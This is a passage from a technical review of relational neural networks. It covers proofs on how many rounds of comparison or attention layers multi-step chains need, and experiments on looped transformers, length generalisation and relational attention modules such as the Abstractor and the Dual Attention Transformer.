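The networks with fewer than four rounds failed even though they could represent the answer. Xu and colleagues prove that a graph network with one or more rounds can approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function of a set of objects that ignores their order, provided that the number of objects has an upper limit and their features are bounded.

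In the proof, the pairwise function ignores the second object in each pair and encodes the first, so the network becomes a Deep Sets model. If the encoding is long enough, the sum preserves all the information about the objects and the final MLP can compute anything from it. A one-round network could judge a four-link chain this way, but its final MLP would have to learn to follow the chain without help from the architecture.

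The construction also requires an upper limit on the number of objects. Its code must be at least as long as the largest set, so it does not provide a single network that works for chains of every length.

### Following four links

Suppose a room contains a loose blue key and four boxes:

- Box A has a blue lock and contains a red key.
- Box B has a red lock and contains a green key.
- Box C has a green lock and contains a yellow key.
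- Box D has a yellow lock and contains the gem.

A loose purple key starts a second chain of four boxes in other colours, the last of which contains a useless key. The task is to determine whether the blue key leads to the gem. Counting matches between keys and locks doesn't help, because swapping the contents of the two chains' last boxes changes the answer but not the number of matches.

One round of comparison finds every match. It shows that the blue key opens box A and that the red key opens box B, but no single pair includes both the blue key and the gem. A network with more rounds can connect the blue key to the gem by recording in each object's vector how far along the chain that object leads.

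In the simplest method, each round moves the blue key's record one box further along the chain, from box A after the first round to box D after the fourth. A chain of n links therefore takes n rounds.

A faster method doubles the reach in each round after the first. Every object finds the box named in its own record and copies that box's record.

| Object | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
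|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key | A | B | D |
| Box A | B | C | D |
| Box B | C | D | D |
| Box C | D | D | D |
| Box D | D | D | D |

In round 3, the blue key's record lists box B, and box B's record already lists box D, so the blue key gains two links in one round. After r rounds, a record reaches 2^(r−1) links, so a chain of n links takes log₂ n + 1 rounds, with the logarithm rounded up.

| Links in the chain | Rounds, one link at a time | Rounds, doubling |
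|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 40 | 7 |

Doubling also explains the monster game result as well as searching from both ends does, since either method reaches eight steps in four rounds. Both fit the finding that Box-World agents needed more than one attention block once distractor branches were three boxes long.

The faster method requires information to pass between objects that share no colour, such as the blue key and box B in round 3. Self-attention allows this, but in a network that passes messages only between matching keys and locks, information moves one link per round.

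A long enough chain will exceed the reach of any fixed number of rounds. With doubling, each extra round doubles the length of chain a network can handle, but the network has to be able to run extra rounds on longer chains.

### Proofs about shallow attention

Theorems about transformers, which consist of layers of self-attention, give firmer limits. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study the composition of two functions. A text might state who everyone's mother is and what everyone's profession is, then ask for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single layer of attention cannot answer all such questions if

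H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where n is the number of people, H the number of heads, d the length of the vectors and p the number of bits in each number.

In the proof, Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen, but Faye does not know that Helen matters, so she has to send the whole table of professions. There are nⁿ possible tables, so identifying one takes n log₂ n bits.

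A layer of attention imposes the same restriction. Its output for the word "John" is a weighted average over all the words, so Faye can summarise her part with a weighted total, which consists of d numbers, and the sum of the weights. This takes (d + 1)p bits per head. If this is less than n log₂ n, at least two different tables produce the same summary, and Xavier gives the wrong answer for one of them.

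With one head, vectors of 64 numbers and 16 bits per number, the summary has 1,040 bits. For 1,000 people the table needs about 9,966 bits, so by the theorem the layer gets at least 30 per cent of random questions wrong. The limit applies only from about 145 people. A table for the 20 colours of Box-World needs 86 bits, so the theorem does not rule out a single layer on puzzles of that size.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extend the result to several layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They consider decoders, in which each word can attend only to earlier words, and put the last function to apply first in the input. A decoder with L layers cannot compose L functions in this order unless its size grows as a power of the input's length, but a very small decoder with L + 1 layers can. An encoder, in which words can attend in both directions, needs only about log L layers.

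This is the first such proof for several layers that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. For two layers, however, it applies only if Hdp is at most n^(1/256), where n is now the length of the input. With the single head from the previous example, n would have to be around 10⁷⁷⁰. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it does not apply directly to networks of practical size.

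*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task closer to the key-and-lock chain. A network starts at the last letter of a sequence, finds the previous occurrence of that letter and moves to the letter just after that occurrence. It repeats this from each new position, for k hops in total. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a", which leads to "b" after one hop and "c" after two.

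A transformer can make k hops with log₂ k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, by repeatedly doubling the number of hops it covers. There is also a proof that, if a well-known conjecture holds, narrow transformers cannot do this with far fewer layers. The conjecture is that when many computers each hold a small part of a graph, they need a number of rounds of communication proportional to log N to tell one loop of N points from two loops of N/2. In terms of keys and locks, every key fits one lock whether the boxes form one loop or two, so the matches alone do not distinguish the two cases.

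Trained networks behaved as the construction predicts. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for eight and six for 16. This is better evidence than the monster game of how depth relates to chain length, because the reach doubled with each added layer. But this experiment, too, tested only hop counts seen in training.

The same paper shows that some kinds of repetition do not help. A narrow recurrent network that reads the sequence once from left to right needs at least k layers for k hops, because the hops go backwards through the sequence while the network moves forwards. A narrow one-layer transformer can follow k hops if it writes out intermediate results and reads them again, but it has to write at least k of them.

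*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) finds that a network can go beyond the doubling range when the facts come in a favourable order. *AgentVidBench* (2026) applies a theorem by Yao and colleagues that any fixed-size transformer that has to answer in one pass fails on some questions with enough hops. The theorem assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the question.

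The limit also depends on the type of layer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a proof that one layer of Strassen attention can compose two functions without growing with the input. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) presents a block that performs m lookups in a row and proves that the block can compose m functions.

### Beyond the sizes seen in training

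A network with enough rounds of comparison can represent the right algorithm, but training on short chains may not find it. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that outside the range of the training data, the outputs of MLPs built from the common operation max(0, ·) soon follow a straight line in any direction away from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in many others. Such an MLP may fit a curve well within the training range and still be badly wrong beyond it.

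Suppose a model judges a chain by whether its number of matches reaches a cut-off, as described earlier. A straight-line cut-off that fits chains of one and two links can be far too low at five. The correct cut-off is also a straight line, since a valid chain has as many matches as links. But an MLP is guaranteed to learn a linear rule everywhere only if its training examples cover every direction from the origin, including negative values. Numbers of links and matches are never negative, so the guarantee does not apply.

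Xu and colleagues conclude that a network extrapolates best if its architecture already contains the non-linear parts of the algorithm. In Bellman–Ford, that part is the minimum, so a graph network that takes the minimum over its messages has to learn only an addition, which is linear. A network that sums its messages has to approximate the minimum with its MLPs, and the approximation becomes inaccurate outside the training range. In their experiments on the shortest-path task, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to new graphs, and those that used sums did not.

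In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a guarantee. They train a network with a built-in minimum on a small set of simple graphs, and minimise

average error + η × number of non-zero weights

The penalty removes every weight that the algorithm does not need. A network whose loss, including the penalty, is close enough to the minimum provably carries out K steps of Bellman–Ford almost exactly, on graphs of any size.

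But a larger graph does not necessarily have longer paths. A network that has learned two steps finds the best routes of up to two steps, whether the graph has ten nodes or a thousand. To follow longer routes, Nerem and colleagues ran a trained two-step network three times, feeding its output back in as input each time. The table gives the relative error in per cent, with and without a penalty on the weights during training.

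| Nodes in the graph | Penalty, two steps | Penalty, six steps | No penalty, two steps | No penalty, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.02 | 6.17 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 2.42 | 8.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.83 | 9.51 |

Without the penalty, the error at six steps was three to five times the error at two, but with it the error hardly changed. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes how a small error ε may grow to as much as Lᵏε after k steps, for some L greater than 1, if each step can magnify earlier errors. The longer routes required repetition, but repetition worked well only because the network had learned the single step very accurately.

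This strongly supports combining a relational bias with a compositional mechanism, but the setting was favourable. The researchers gave the network the graph and its distances directly, and they chose the minimum because they knew the algorithm.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend the guarantee to a broader class of algorithms. Their main condition is that a finite training set can include a close enough example for every possible input, however large. Averages, minimums and maximums meet this condition, but a plain sum over a fully connected graph does not, because the total keeps growing as objects are added.

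The Relation Network takes a plain sum over all pairs, so this guarantee does not cover it if the number of objects can grow without limit. It could still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Wittig and colleagues also rely on carefully chosen training sets, and they do not prove that ordinary training will find the right weights. In their experiments, training did find them for two and three steps of Bellman–Ford, and error did not increase on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes.

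*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) identifies tasks that an idealised transformer cannot generalise to every length. In this model, the information that passes from the first half of an input to the second grows only logarithmically with the input's length, but checking whether the two halves are identical requires far more.

### Do the proofs apply to WReN and PrediNet?

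None of these results proves that WReN or PrediNet had to fail on ConceptWorld's chains. A network could judge those chains by counting matches, a method that aligns well with a single round of comparison followed by a count. If anything, the theory of alignment predicts that WReN should learn to count from relatively few examples. WReN's failure on longer chains is easier to explain by poor extrapolation or poor training than by a shortage of rounds.

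The growing sum doesn't fully explain the failure either. If WReN used the cells of a feature map as its entities, it added up the same number of pairs however long the chain was, and only the number of cells that contained a key or a lock increased.

The theorem of Peng and colleagues does not apply to a Relation Network, because the proof depends on Faye summarising her facts without seeing Grace's, and a Relation Network compares facts from both tables directly. Given the question about John, g can output "doctor" for the pair "John's mother is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", and 0 for every other pair. The sum is then the correct answer, for any number of people. One round of pairwise comparison can therefore compose two functions, which one layer of standard attention cannot do once the tables are large enough. With three functions, no single pair contains all the facts needed, so f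 has to work out the answer from the sum of g's outputs.

PrediNet uses attention, but it computes its queries from all the entities together. In the three-person story, Faye's summary would depend on a query computed partly from Grace, so the proof as it stands does not cover PrediNet. ConceptWorld also has only five colours, far too few for the bound to matter.

A fairer test of the number of rounds would use images in which counting cannot work, such as the room with two loose keys. It would keep the encoder, the training data and the number of weights the same, and vary only how many times the network compares its entities. If the theory is right, networks with one round should need many more examples as the chains in training get longer, and extra rounds should reduce that number.

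## Does adding repetition or hierarchy fix the failure on longer chains?

Repetition lets a relational network solve multi-step problems that it can't solve with a single round of comparison, but the network still doesn't reliably generalise to chains much longer than those in training. In one of the most successful experiments, a looped network solved problems four times as large as any it had trained on, but it also needed supervision of every step, discrete intermediate results and training in correcting errors. There is less evidence on hierarchy, because the main experiments with it did not test deeper problems.

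### Repeating the comparison

The recurrent relational network of Palm and colleagues is the closest thing to a Relation Network with a compositional mechanism added. Each object j has a state hⱼ, which starts as its input vector xⱼ. At step t, the network computes

mⱼᵗ = Σᵢ g(hᵢᵗ⁻¹, hⱼᵗ⁻¹)

hⱼᵗ = u(hⱼᵗ⁻¹, xⱼ, mⱼᵗ)

where the sum runs over the objects connected to j. As in a Relation Network, g is one learned function for every pair. The second function, u, updates each object's state. Both keep the same weights at every step, so the network can run for as many steps as the user likes. It also receives xⱼ again each time, which saves it from having to remember the input.

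Palm and colleagues built the Pretty-CLEVR dataset to isolate the effect of the number of rounds. Each scene contains eight coloured shapes. A question names a starting object and a number of jumps from zero to seven, and asks for the colour or shape of the last object. Each jump starts where the previous one ended, as with keys and locks, and goes to the nearest object not yet visited.

An otherwise identical network with only one step could answer questions with zero or one jump, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. The recurrent network, trained with four steps, generally did well when it ran for at least as many steps as there were jumps. This is unusually direct evidence that a relational network needs repetition to follow chains. But the experiment did not test chains longer than those in training, which covered every number of jumps. The networks also received exact positions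 and distances instead of pixels.

Sudoku requires many more steps. Palm and colleagues treated each of the 81 cells as an object and connected it to the 20 cells in the same row, column or box. They trained the network on 180,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, running it for 32 steps. It solved 94.1 per cent of the hardest test puzzles, those with 17 digits. Running the trained network for 64 steps raised this to 96.6 per cent.

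The same network with one step solved none of these puzzles. This is unsurprising, because in one step a cell receives information from only 20 others, so most of the grid cannot affect its answer. A better comparison is a second one-step network that summed the states of all the cells, much like the original Relation Network, and passed the total to an MLP. It also solved none, despite having more than four times as many weights as the recurrent network.

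The extra steps show that the network had learned a procedure that keeps working past the 32 steps of its training. This was partly due to the training method, which penalised wrong digits after every step. A version penalised only after the last step was harder to train, did worse and did not learn to settle on an answer. The test puzzles were no harder than those in training, so the network ran for more steps but was not tested on longer problems.

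Repetition made almost no difference on the bAbI questions about short texts. The recurrent network passed all 20 tasks in 13 of 15 runs, but its average error was 0.46 per cent after three steps and 0.48 per cent after one. The Relation Network's failures on the bAbI tasks that combine two or three facts are therefore weak evidence that one round is too few.

### Looping a block of attention

A looped transformer applies the same few self-attention layers several times. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps a network combine facts it has memorised. For example, a network might learn that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, then have to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without writing down any intermediate step.

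The researchers made up 40,000 such facts about 2,000 entities. The networks learned every fact individually, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training. Each test question combined two of these held-out facts. A four-layer network failed completely when it ran once per question, but learned the task when it ran two, four or eight times. An ordinary eight-layer network also failed, although it did as much computation as the four-layer network run twice.

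The benefit therefore came from reusing the weights rather than from the extra depth. Kohli and colleagues explain that an ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. A fact that appeared only alone in training may be stored only in the early layers, where the second step cannot use it. A looped network reuses the same layers at each step, so every fact is available at every step.

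This is generalisation to new combinations at a fixed depth, which a relational bias alone was supposed to provide. Kohli and colleagues report that looped networks could answer questions deeper than those in training if they ran for more loops, and that training with a varying number of loops worked best. But too many loops turned correct answers into wrong ones, a problem Kohli and colleagues call overthinking, and this limited the depth the networks could reach.

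Looping did not help with deeper problems in the grid tasks of Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues. After training on problems with one or two transformations, their looped transformer produced the right grid for 82.0 per cent of familiar problems but only 7.2 per cent of problems with three transformations. A transformer without a loop, adapted to grids in other ways, scored 63.3 per cent on the familiar problems and 8.3 per cent on the deeper ones. The looped transformer did better when the transformations were familiar but the objects were more complex than in training, scoring 37.5 per cent against 19.0 per cent for the transformer without a loop.

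### What goes wrong in long runs

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined what two kinds of looped transformer learn to compute and why they eventually fail. The networks started from an entity and followed a chain of relations, such as "spouse of" and then "employer of". They trained on chains of up to 11 relations, with only the final answer as feedback.

The first kind runs one loop per input symbol and receives the input again each time. It learned something very close to the recursive rule for keys and locks. One position in the network holds the current entity, and in each loop the network finds the next relation and replaces the entity with the result. When Liang and colleagues swapped in an entity from another chain, the network applied the next relation to the new entity. With 14 relations, three more than in training, all the intermediate entities were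 still correct.

With inputs of 30 symbols, the network took the next step correctly only 5.5 per cent of the time for relations 12 to 19. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state that held the current entity with the corresponding state from a run on just the first 20 symbols of the same input, and accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent. The network could still carry out these steps, but the longer input had damaged the state it was working on.

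The second kind of network receives the input only once and passes its intermediate results along the sequence. In these networks, a result could remain correct but become unusable for the next step. After a few extra loops, Liang and colleagues could still read the correct entity from a state 96.9 per cent of the time, but a score for how well the network took the next step from that state fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to the state raised the score to 0.698. Training on short chains does not guarantee that, over many loops, each result will stay in a form the next step can use.

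Neither kind of network recovered well from its mistakes. As in Box-World, longer chains give a network more chances to make an error, even if every step is equally reliable. In these networks, each step also became more likely to fail in long runs, so accuracy fell faster than the number of steps alone would explain.

A correct answer to a long problem does not prove that a network followed every step, either. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies a running number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. Suppose M is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. A running number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, so the answer is 6 whatever happened before the last two steps. Both kinds of network extended to longer problems more often when M allowed such shortcuts than when M was prime. In some of the successful cases, the early intermediate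 results were hard to find in the network.

### Knowing when to stop

A looped network also needs a rule for how many loops to run. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules on four tasks: adding binary numbers, a task with nested brackets, listing the distinct symbols in a sequence, and copying a sequence. The networks were trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60.

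Under the first rule, a network always ran 20 loops. Under the second, it ran one loop per symbol. The third rule varied the second rule's number of loops at random by up to five during training. Under the fourth, a small added module learned which numbers of loops led to the fewest errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the longer inputs. The figure in brackets is what the same networks would have scored with the best number of loops for each input, chosen using the correct answers.

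| Task | Always 20 | One per symbol | Varied at random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.8 (34.2) | 14.3 (22.1) | 29.6 (30.9) | 39.2 (45.0) |
| Brackets | 51.8 (84.6) | 34.2 (66.6) | 85.4 (88.2) | 93.2 (97.5) |
| Distinct symbols | 24.4 (66.1) | 64.5 (78.5) | 68.8 (73.2) | 77.5 (82.8) |
| Copying | 33.0 (62.3) | 43.8 (68.7) | 54.4 (55.9) | 41.3 (43.2) |

Under the two fixed rules, many networks reached the right answer after some number of loops but did not stop at that point. Randomly varying the number of loops during training nearly eliminated this problem, probably because it trains a network to give the same answer at neighbouring numbers of loops. It also made training more consistent. With one loop per symbol, all the networks did well on the lengths seen in training, but some could add much longer numbers while others failed just past length 20, depending on the training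 run.

A good stopping rule does not help if the loop computes the wrong thing. On copying, networks with the learned rule all performed similarly poorly. On addition, even with ideal stopping, average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent only up to 30 digits. Ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers did worse, and their performance declined sharply just beyond the training lengths, so the loop did help.

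### Supervising and cleaning up each step

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, added several aids to the loop, one after another. Their task is arithmetic on variables that depend on one another, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, if a = 20, b = 2 and c = 6, then d = a + b is 22, e = b + c is 8, and d × e is 176, which leaves 15. The network must find the value of every variable, and one mistake counts as failure. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128.

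The natural method is to work out d and e in one loop and their product in the next. The researchers encouraged this in three ways:

- **Step-by-step supervision.** After loop t, training penalises errors in every value that t steps are enough to compute.
- **Discrete states.** After each loop, the network converts its vectors into definite symbols, such as "variable d, value 22", and turns these back into vectors for the next loop. Small inaccuracies then can't build up.
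- **Error correction.** During training, the researchers occasionally replaced some values with wrong ones, so that the network learned to notice and repair them.

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Loop, trained on final answers only | Failed on all but small problems, even within the training range |
| Ordinary transformer that writes out its steps | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, some success up to about 40 |
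| Loop with supervised steps | Better than written steps, but accuracy slowly fell as problems grew |
| The same with discrete states | Clearly better on large problems |
| The same with error correction | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

Repetition alone barely improved on no repetition. The comparison is a little unfair because the network in the first row did not adjust its number of loops to the problem, whereas the supervised networks did. But the later rows show that a loop with the right number of repetitions still loses accuracy unless something keeps its intermediate results clean.

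Box-World provides similar help from outside the network, because the agent sees an updated picture after every move, which removes any vagueness in its internal state. This may be one reason the relational agent performed so well with ten boxes.

The nearly perfect result depends on knowledge that is often unavailable. Altabaa and colleagues knew the algorithm, could label every intermediate value, and gave the network symbols instead of images. Their experiment shows that a relational network with a compositional mechanism can generalise to much larger problems, but not that it would discover the algorithm on its own.

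### Tiny recursive models

Since 2025, small looped networks have also done well on puzzles without being taught the steps. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights and uses two small networks that update at different rates. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with one two-layer network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model.

The model keeps a current answer y and a working state z. It updates z several times using the question, y and z, then uses z to improve y, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that a separate output determines when to stop, and that the model's accuracy is about 86 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 55.0 per cent for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and 98.75 and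 99.90 per cent for two later designs.

The Tiny Recursive Model also scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle illustrates a new rule with a few pairs of grids. It scored 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that most large language models did worse at the time.

Researchers disagree about which part of these models matters. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites several analyses in which networks with a single state did about as well as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and one that attributes that model's ARC results mainly to the outer cycle of refining the answer. But in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 15.5 points lower on Sudoku-Extreme with only one state. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that follow-up studies credit much of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance to supervision at many steps and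 to extra training examples made by altering existing ones. Palm and colleagues had also found that supervision at every step was important for Sudoku.

These scores are good evidence that repetition helps with long searches, but they provide little evidence about longer chains, since a Sudoku grid always has 81 cells.

### Relations among relations

A network can also stack different relational layers instead of repeating one step, so that the second layer compares the patterns found by the first. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, by Altabaa and Lafferty, does this with a design modelled on CNNs, but applies its small templates to groups of objects instead of image patches.

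The network first compares every pair of objects on several learned scales, which gives a table of numbers R[i, j, k] for objects i and j and scale k. For a group G of three objects, say, and a learned template w, it then computes

Σ R[i, j, k] · w[i, j, k]

summing over all pairs in the group and all scales. A template with positive weights for the outer two objects and negative weights for the other pairs responds strongly to any ABA pattern, whatever the objects are. With 16 templates, each group gets a vector of 16 numbers that describes its internal relations. These vectors can serve as the objects of another such layer.

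Altabaa and Lafferty compared this design with PrediNet and CoRelNet on the Relations Game. The table shows accuracy (%) on striped squares after training on pentominoes.

| Task | Relational convolution | CoRelNet | PrediNet | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 97.4 | 72.4 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 97.6 |
| Between | 98.8 | 58.2 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 97.1 |
| Occurs | 88.0 | 51.8 | 77.5 | 72.4 | 95.3 |
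| Xoccurs | 94.6 | 60.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 59.0 |
| Match rows | 87.0 | 58.1 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 48.9 |

The relational convolution had its largest lead on matching rows, the one task that clearly requires comparing relations with one another. But on hexominoes, which look more like the training shapes, CoRelNet scored 94.2 per cent on the same task, close to the relational convolution's 96.1. CoRelNet can evidently learn to match patterns without a relational layer for groups, and it probably failed on striped squares because it compared individual objects poorly.

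These CoRelNet scores are much lower than some earlier ones partly because Altabaa and Lafferty deliberately left out context normalisation. They point out that, for two objects, this normalisation turns each feature into 0 if the objects agree on it and into 1 and −1 if they differ. It therefore makes the same/different comparison before the network has learned anything, which casts some doubt on how much of the earlier success of CoRelNet and similar designs came from their architecture. PrediNet had only four heads here, not 32, which is too few to compare every pair within two rows of three.

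The second test used the card game SET. Each card has a colour, number, shape and fill, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, they are all the same or all different. The networks had to judge whether five cards contained a set, and the sets in the test had not appeared in training. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Network | Accuracy (per cent) |
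|---|---|
| Relational convolution | 97.9 |
| Best graph network | 67.5 |
| LSTM | 60.9 |
| CoRelNet | 56.3 |
| Transformer | 56.3 |
| PrediNet | 51.3 |
| CNN | 50.6 |

Altabaa and Lafferty tuned the other networks in 1,600 training runs and used the default settings for their own, so tuning does not explain the gap. They conclude that a network needs both a relational bias and compositionality to learn such relations efficiently. Klinger and colleagues suspected something similar. PrediNet and CoRelNet, for example, have a relational bias but lack compositionality.

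But the models differed in more than hierarchy. When the relational convolution had just one scale for comparing cards, as CoRelNet does, only one of ten runs learned the game, and the others stayed below 65 per cent. When its comparisons were not symmetric, it fitted the training data but did not generalise. The researchers also fixed the group size at three, the number of cards in a set.

Both comparisons used networks with a single layer of relational convolution followed by an MLP, so neither tested stacked layers. Altabaa and Lafferty acknowledge that none of their tasks goes beyond relations between relations, and leave harder tasks to future work. A stack of fixed height would also have too few levels for a long enough chain.

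### Explicit rules and modules

Neural Logic Machines, which Dong, Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019, store each property or relation as a table of truth values, with one entry for every object, pair or triple. Each layer applies the same small MLP to all the entries of a table and can express "for some object" and "for all objects". For example, one layer can compute who is a grandparent from a table of parents, since x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y who is a parent of z.

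Such a rule does not refer to any particular person, so the same weights work for any number of people. Networks trained on families of 20 people answered questions about families of 100 without errors. Others learned to sort lists and stack blocks on small examples and could then do the same on larger ones. The inputs were symbols, so the networks did not have to find objects in images.

However, the chain from grandparent to grandchild is the same length in a larger family. Larger sorting and block-stacking problems need more steps, but the network makes one move at a time and then receives the updated state, as in Box-World. A Neural Logic Machine with a fixed number of layers still has limited lookahead, like the three-layer network that failed on larger maps in Mao and colleagues' truck-routing task.

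The Compositional Recursive Learner, one of the two designs that Klinger and colleagues suggested trying, has no fixed number of steps. It consists of several small modules and a controller, which repeatedly selects a module and the part of the problem to apply it to, and determines when to stop. In arithmetic, a module might replace "3 × 4" with a single number, which leaves a shorter expression of the same kind. Chang, Gupta and colleagues, who proposed the design in 2018, found that it solved longer expressions than those in training, while networks without this structure did not. Each module application shortens the problem, as opening a box does in Box-World, but here the repetition happens inside the learner. Training is difficult because the controller has to learn useful sequences of modules by trial and error.

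### Training on many composition tasks

Meta-learning can encourage composition without changing the architecture. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small language tasks. In each task, made-up words had new meanings, and the network had to interpret a new combination of them from a few examples. Because the meanings kept changing, the network couldn't succeed by memorising them and had to learn how to combine whatever the examples defined.

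Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to abstract spatial puzzles in 2025. The network saw examples in which a shape's form, colour or neighbours determined how it changed, for example by moving or rotating, and had to apply several of these changes together. A transformer with only 5.7 million weights succeeded on new combinations and did much better than several large language models, including GPT-4o.

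By contrast, the transformers that Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained conventionally failed almost completely. The two sets of puzzles are too different to compare directly, however, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues consider the spatial puzzles more limited in scope. In both meta-learning studies, the test tasks had the same form as the training tasks, so success shows that a network can combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni's method failed on commands that required longer outputs than any in training.

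## Do large general-purpose models still gain from a relational bias?

A separate relational module lets a transformer learn relational tasks from fewer examples. In language modelling the gain is small, and in an experiment with three model sizes it shrank as the models grew. Leading general-purpose models now solve visual puzzles that earlier networks could not, apparently without a relational module. But they also write out their reasoning step by step, which gives them a form of repetition that the Relation Network, WReN and PrediNet lack.

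### Passing on symbols instead of features

Self-attention already compares every pair of objects, but what it passes on is a mixture of the objects' features. As Webb and colleagues point out, this breaks the relational bottleneck, which lets only relations through to later stages. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, kept the comparison and changed what it carries. Their module, the Abstractor, computes

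A = σ( QKᵀ ) S

where Q and K are queries and keys made from the objects and σ is usually a softmax. In ordinary self-attention, the values V would stand in place of S. The rows of S are symbols, which are vectors that identify objects without describing them. In the simplest version, the first object in the input gets the first symbol and the second object gets the second, whatever they look like.

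In the earlier scene of a red, a blue and another red object, self-attention gave the left object a vector for something red halfway between the two red ones. If the three symbols are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the Abstractor gives the left object (½, 0, ½), which records that it matches the first and third objects. Two purple objects in place of the red ones would produce the same vector, as long as the queries and keys score them as a match. The Abstractor returns one vector per object, so a second layer can compare the relations found by the first, but the number of layers is still fixed before training.

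One experiment tested an order relation on 64 random vectors. The networks trained on up to half of the 4,096 ordered pairs and judged pairs they had not seen. The Abstractor learned the task, PrediNet had limited success, and an MLP and the standard CoRelNet failed completely. CoRelNet's dot product gives (x, y) and (y, x) the same score, so it cannot represent "comes before". A version that applies a separate learned matrix to each object succeeded. The same change had made CoRelNet worse at recognising sameness in new objects, so the best form of bias depends on the relation.

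The order of each unseen pair follows from familiar pairs by transitivity (if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c). A network doesn't need to apply this rule repeatedly, because it can learn a position on a scale for each of the 64 objects and compare any two positions in one step.

The strongest evidence for the symbols comes from a task of sorting ten objects. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer, and far fewer than an otherwise identical control that used ordinary attention, which carries features, instead of relational attention.

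### Two kinds of attention side by side

A strict bottleneck suits sorting but not language, where the meaning of each word matters as well as its relations to others. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, therefore gave each layer of a transformer two kinds of attention head. In their Dual Attention Transformer (DAT), ordinary heads pass on features, while relational heads compute

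aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ( r(xᵢ, xⱼ) W_r + sⱼ W_s )

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from object i to object j, and sⱼ is j's symbol. The vector r(xᵢ, xⱼ) lists several comparisons of the two objects, each a dot product of learned projections, and W_r and W_s are learned matrices. A relational head can therefore convey that the third object has the same colour as object i but a different shape. An Abstractor head uses a single number both to select an object and to describe the relation to it, whereas the DAT selects with αᵢⱼ and describes the relation with r(xᵢ, xⱼ). The DAT has a relational bias but no bottleneck, because its ordinary heads still carry features to every later layer.

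On the Relations Game, the DAT consistently learned from fewer images than a standard transformer, and the difference was greatest on the row-matching task. CoRelNet, which has a strict bottleneck, did slightly better than the DAT.

Altabaa and Lafferty also tested five kinds of mathematics problem. On linear equations, a DAT with four layers predicted 73.1 per cent of the answers' characters correctly, against 53.2 per cent for a slightly larger transformer. But a transformer with two layers scored 64.0 per cent, so much of the gap comes from the transformer getting worse with depth. On the other four kinds, at the largest size reported for both designs, the DAT led by at most 2.2 percentage points. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the DAT classified 89.7 per cent correctly, against 86.4 per cent for the transformer.

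### A smaller gain in language modelling

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ )

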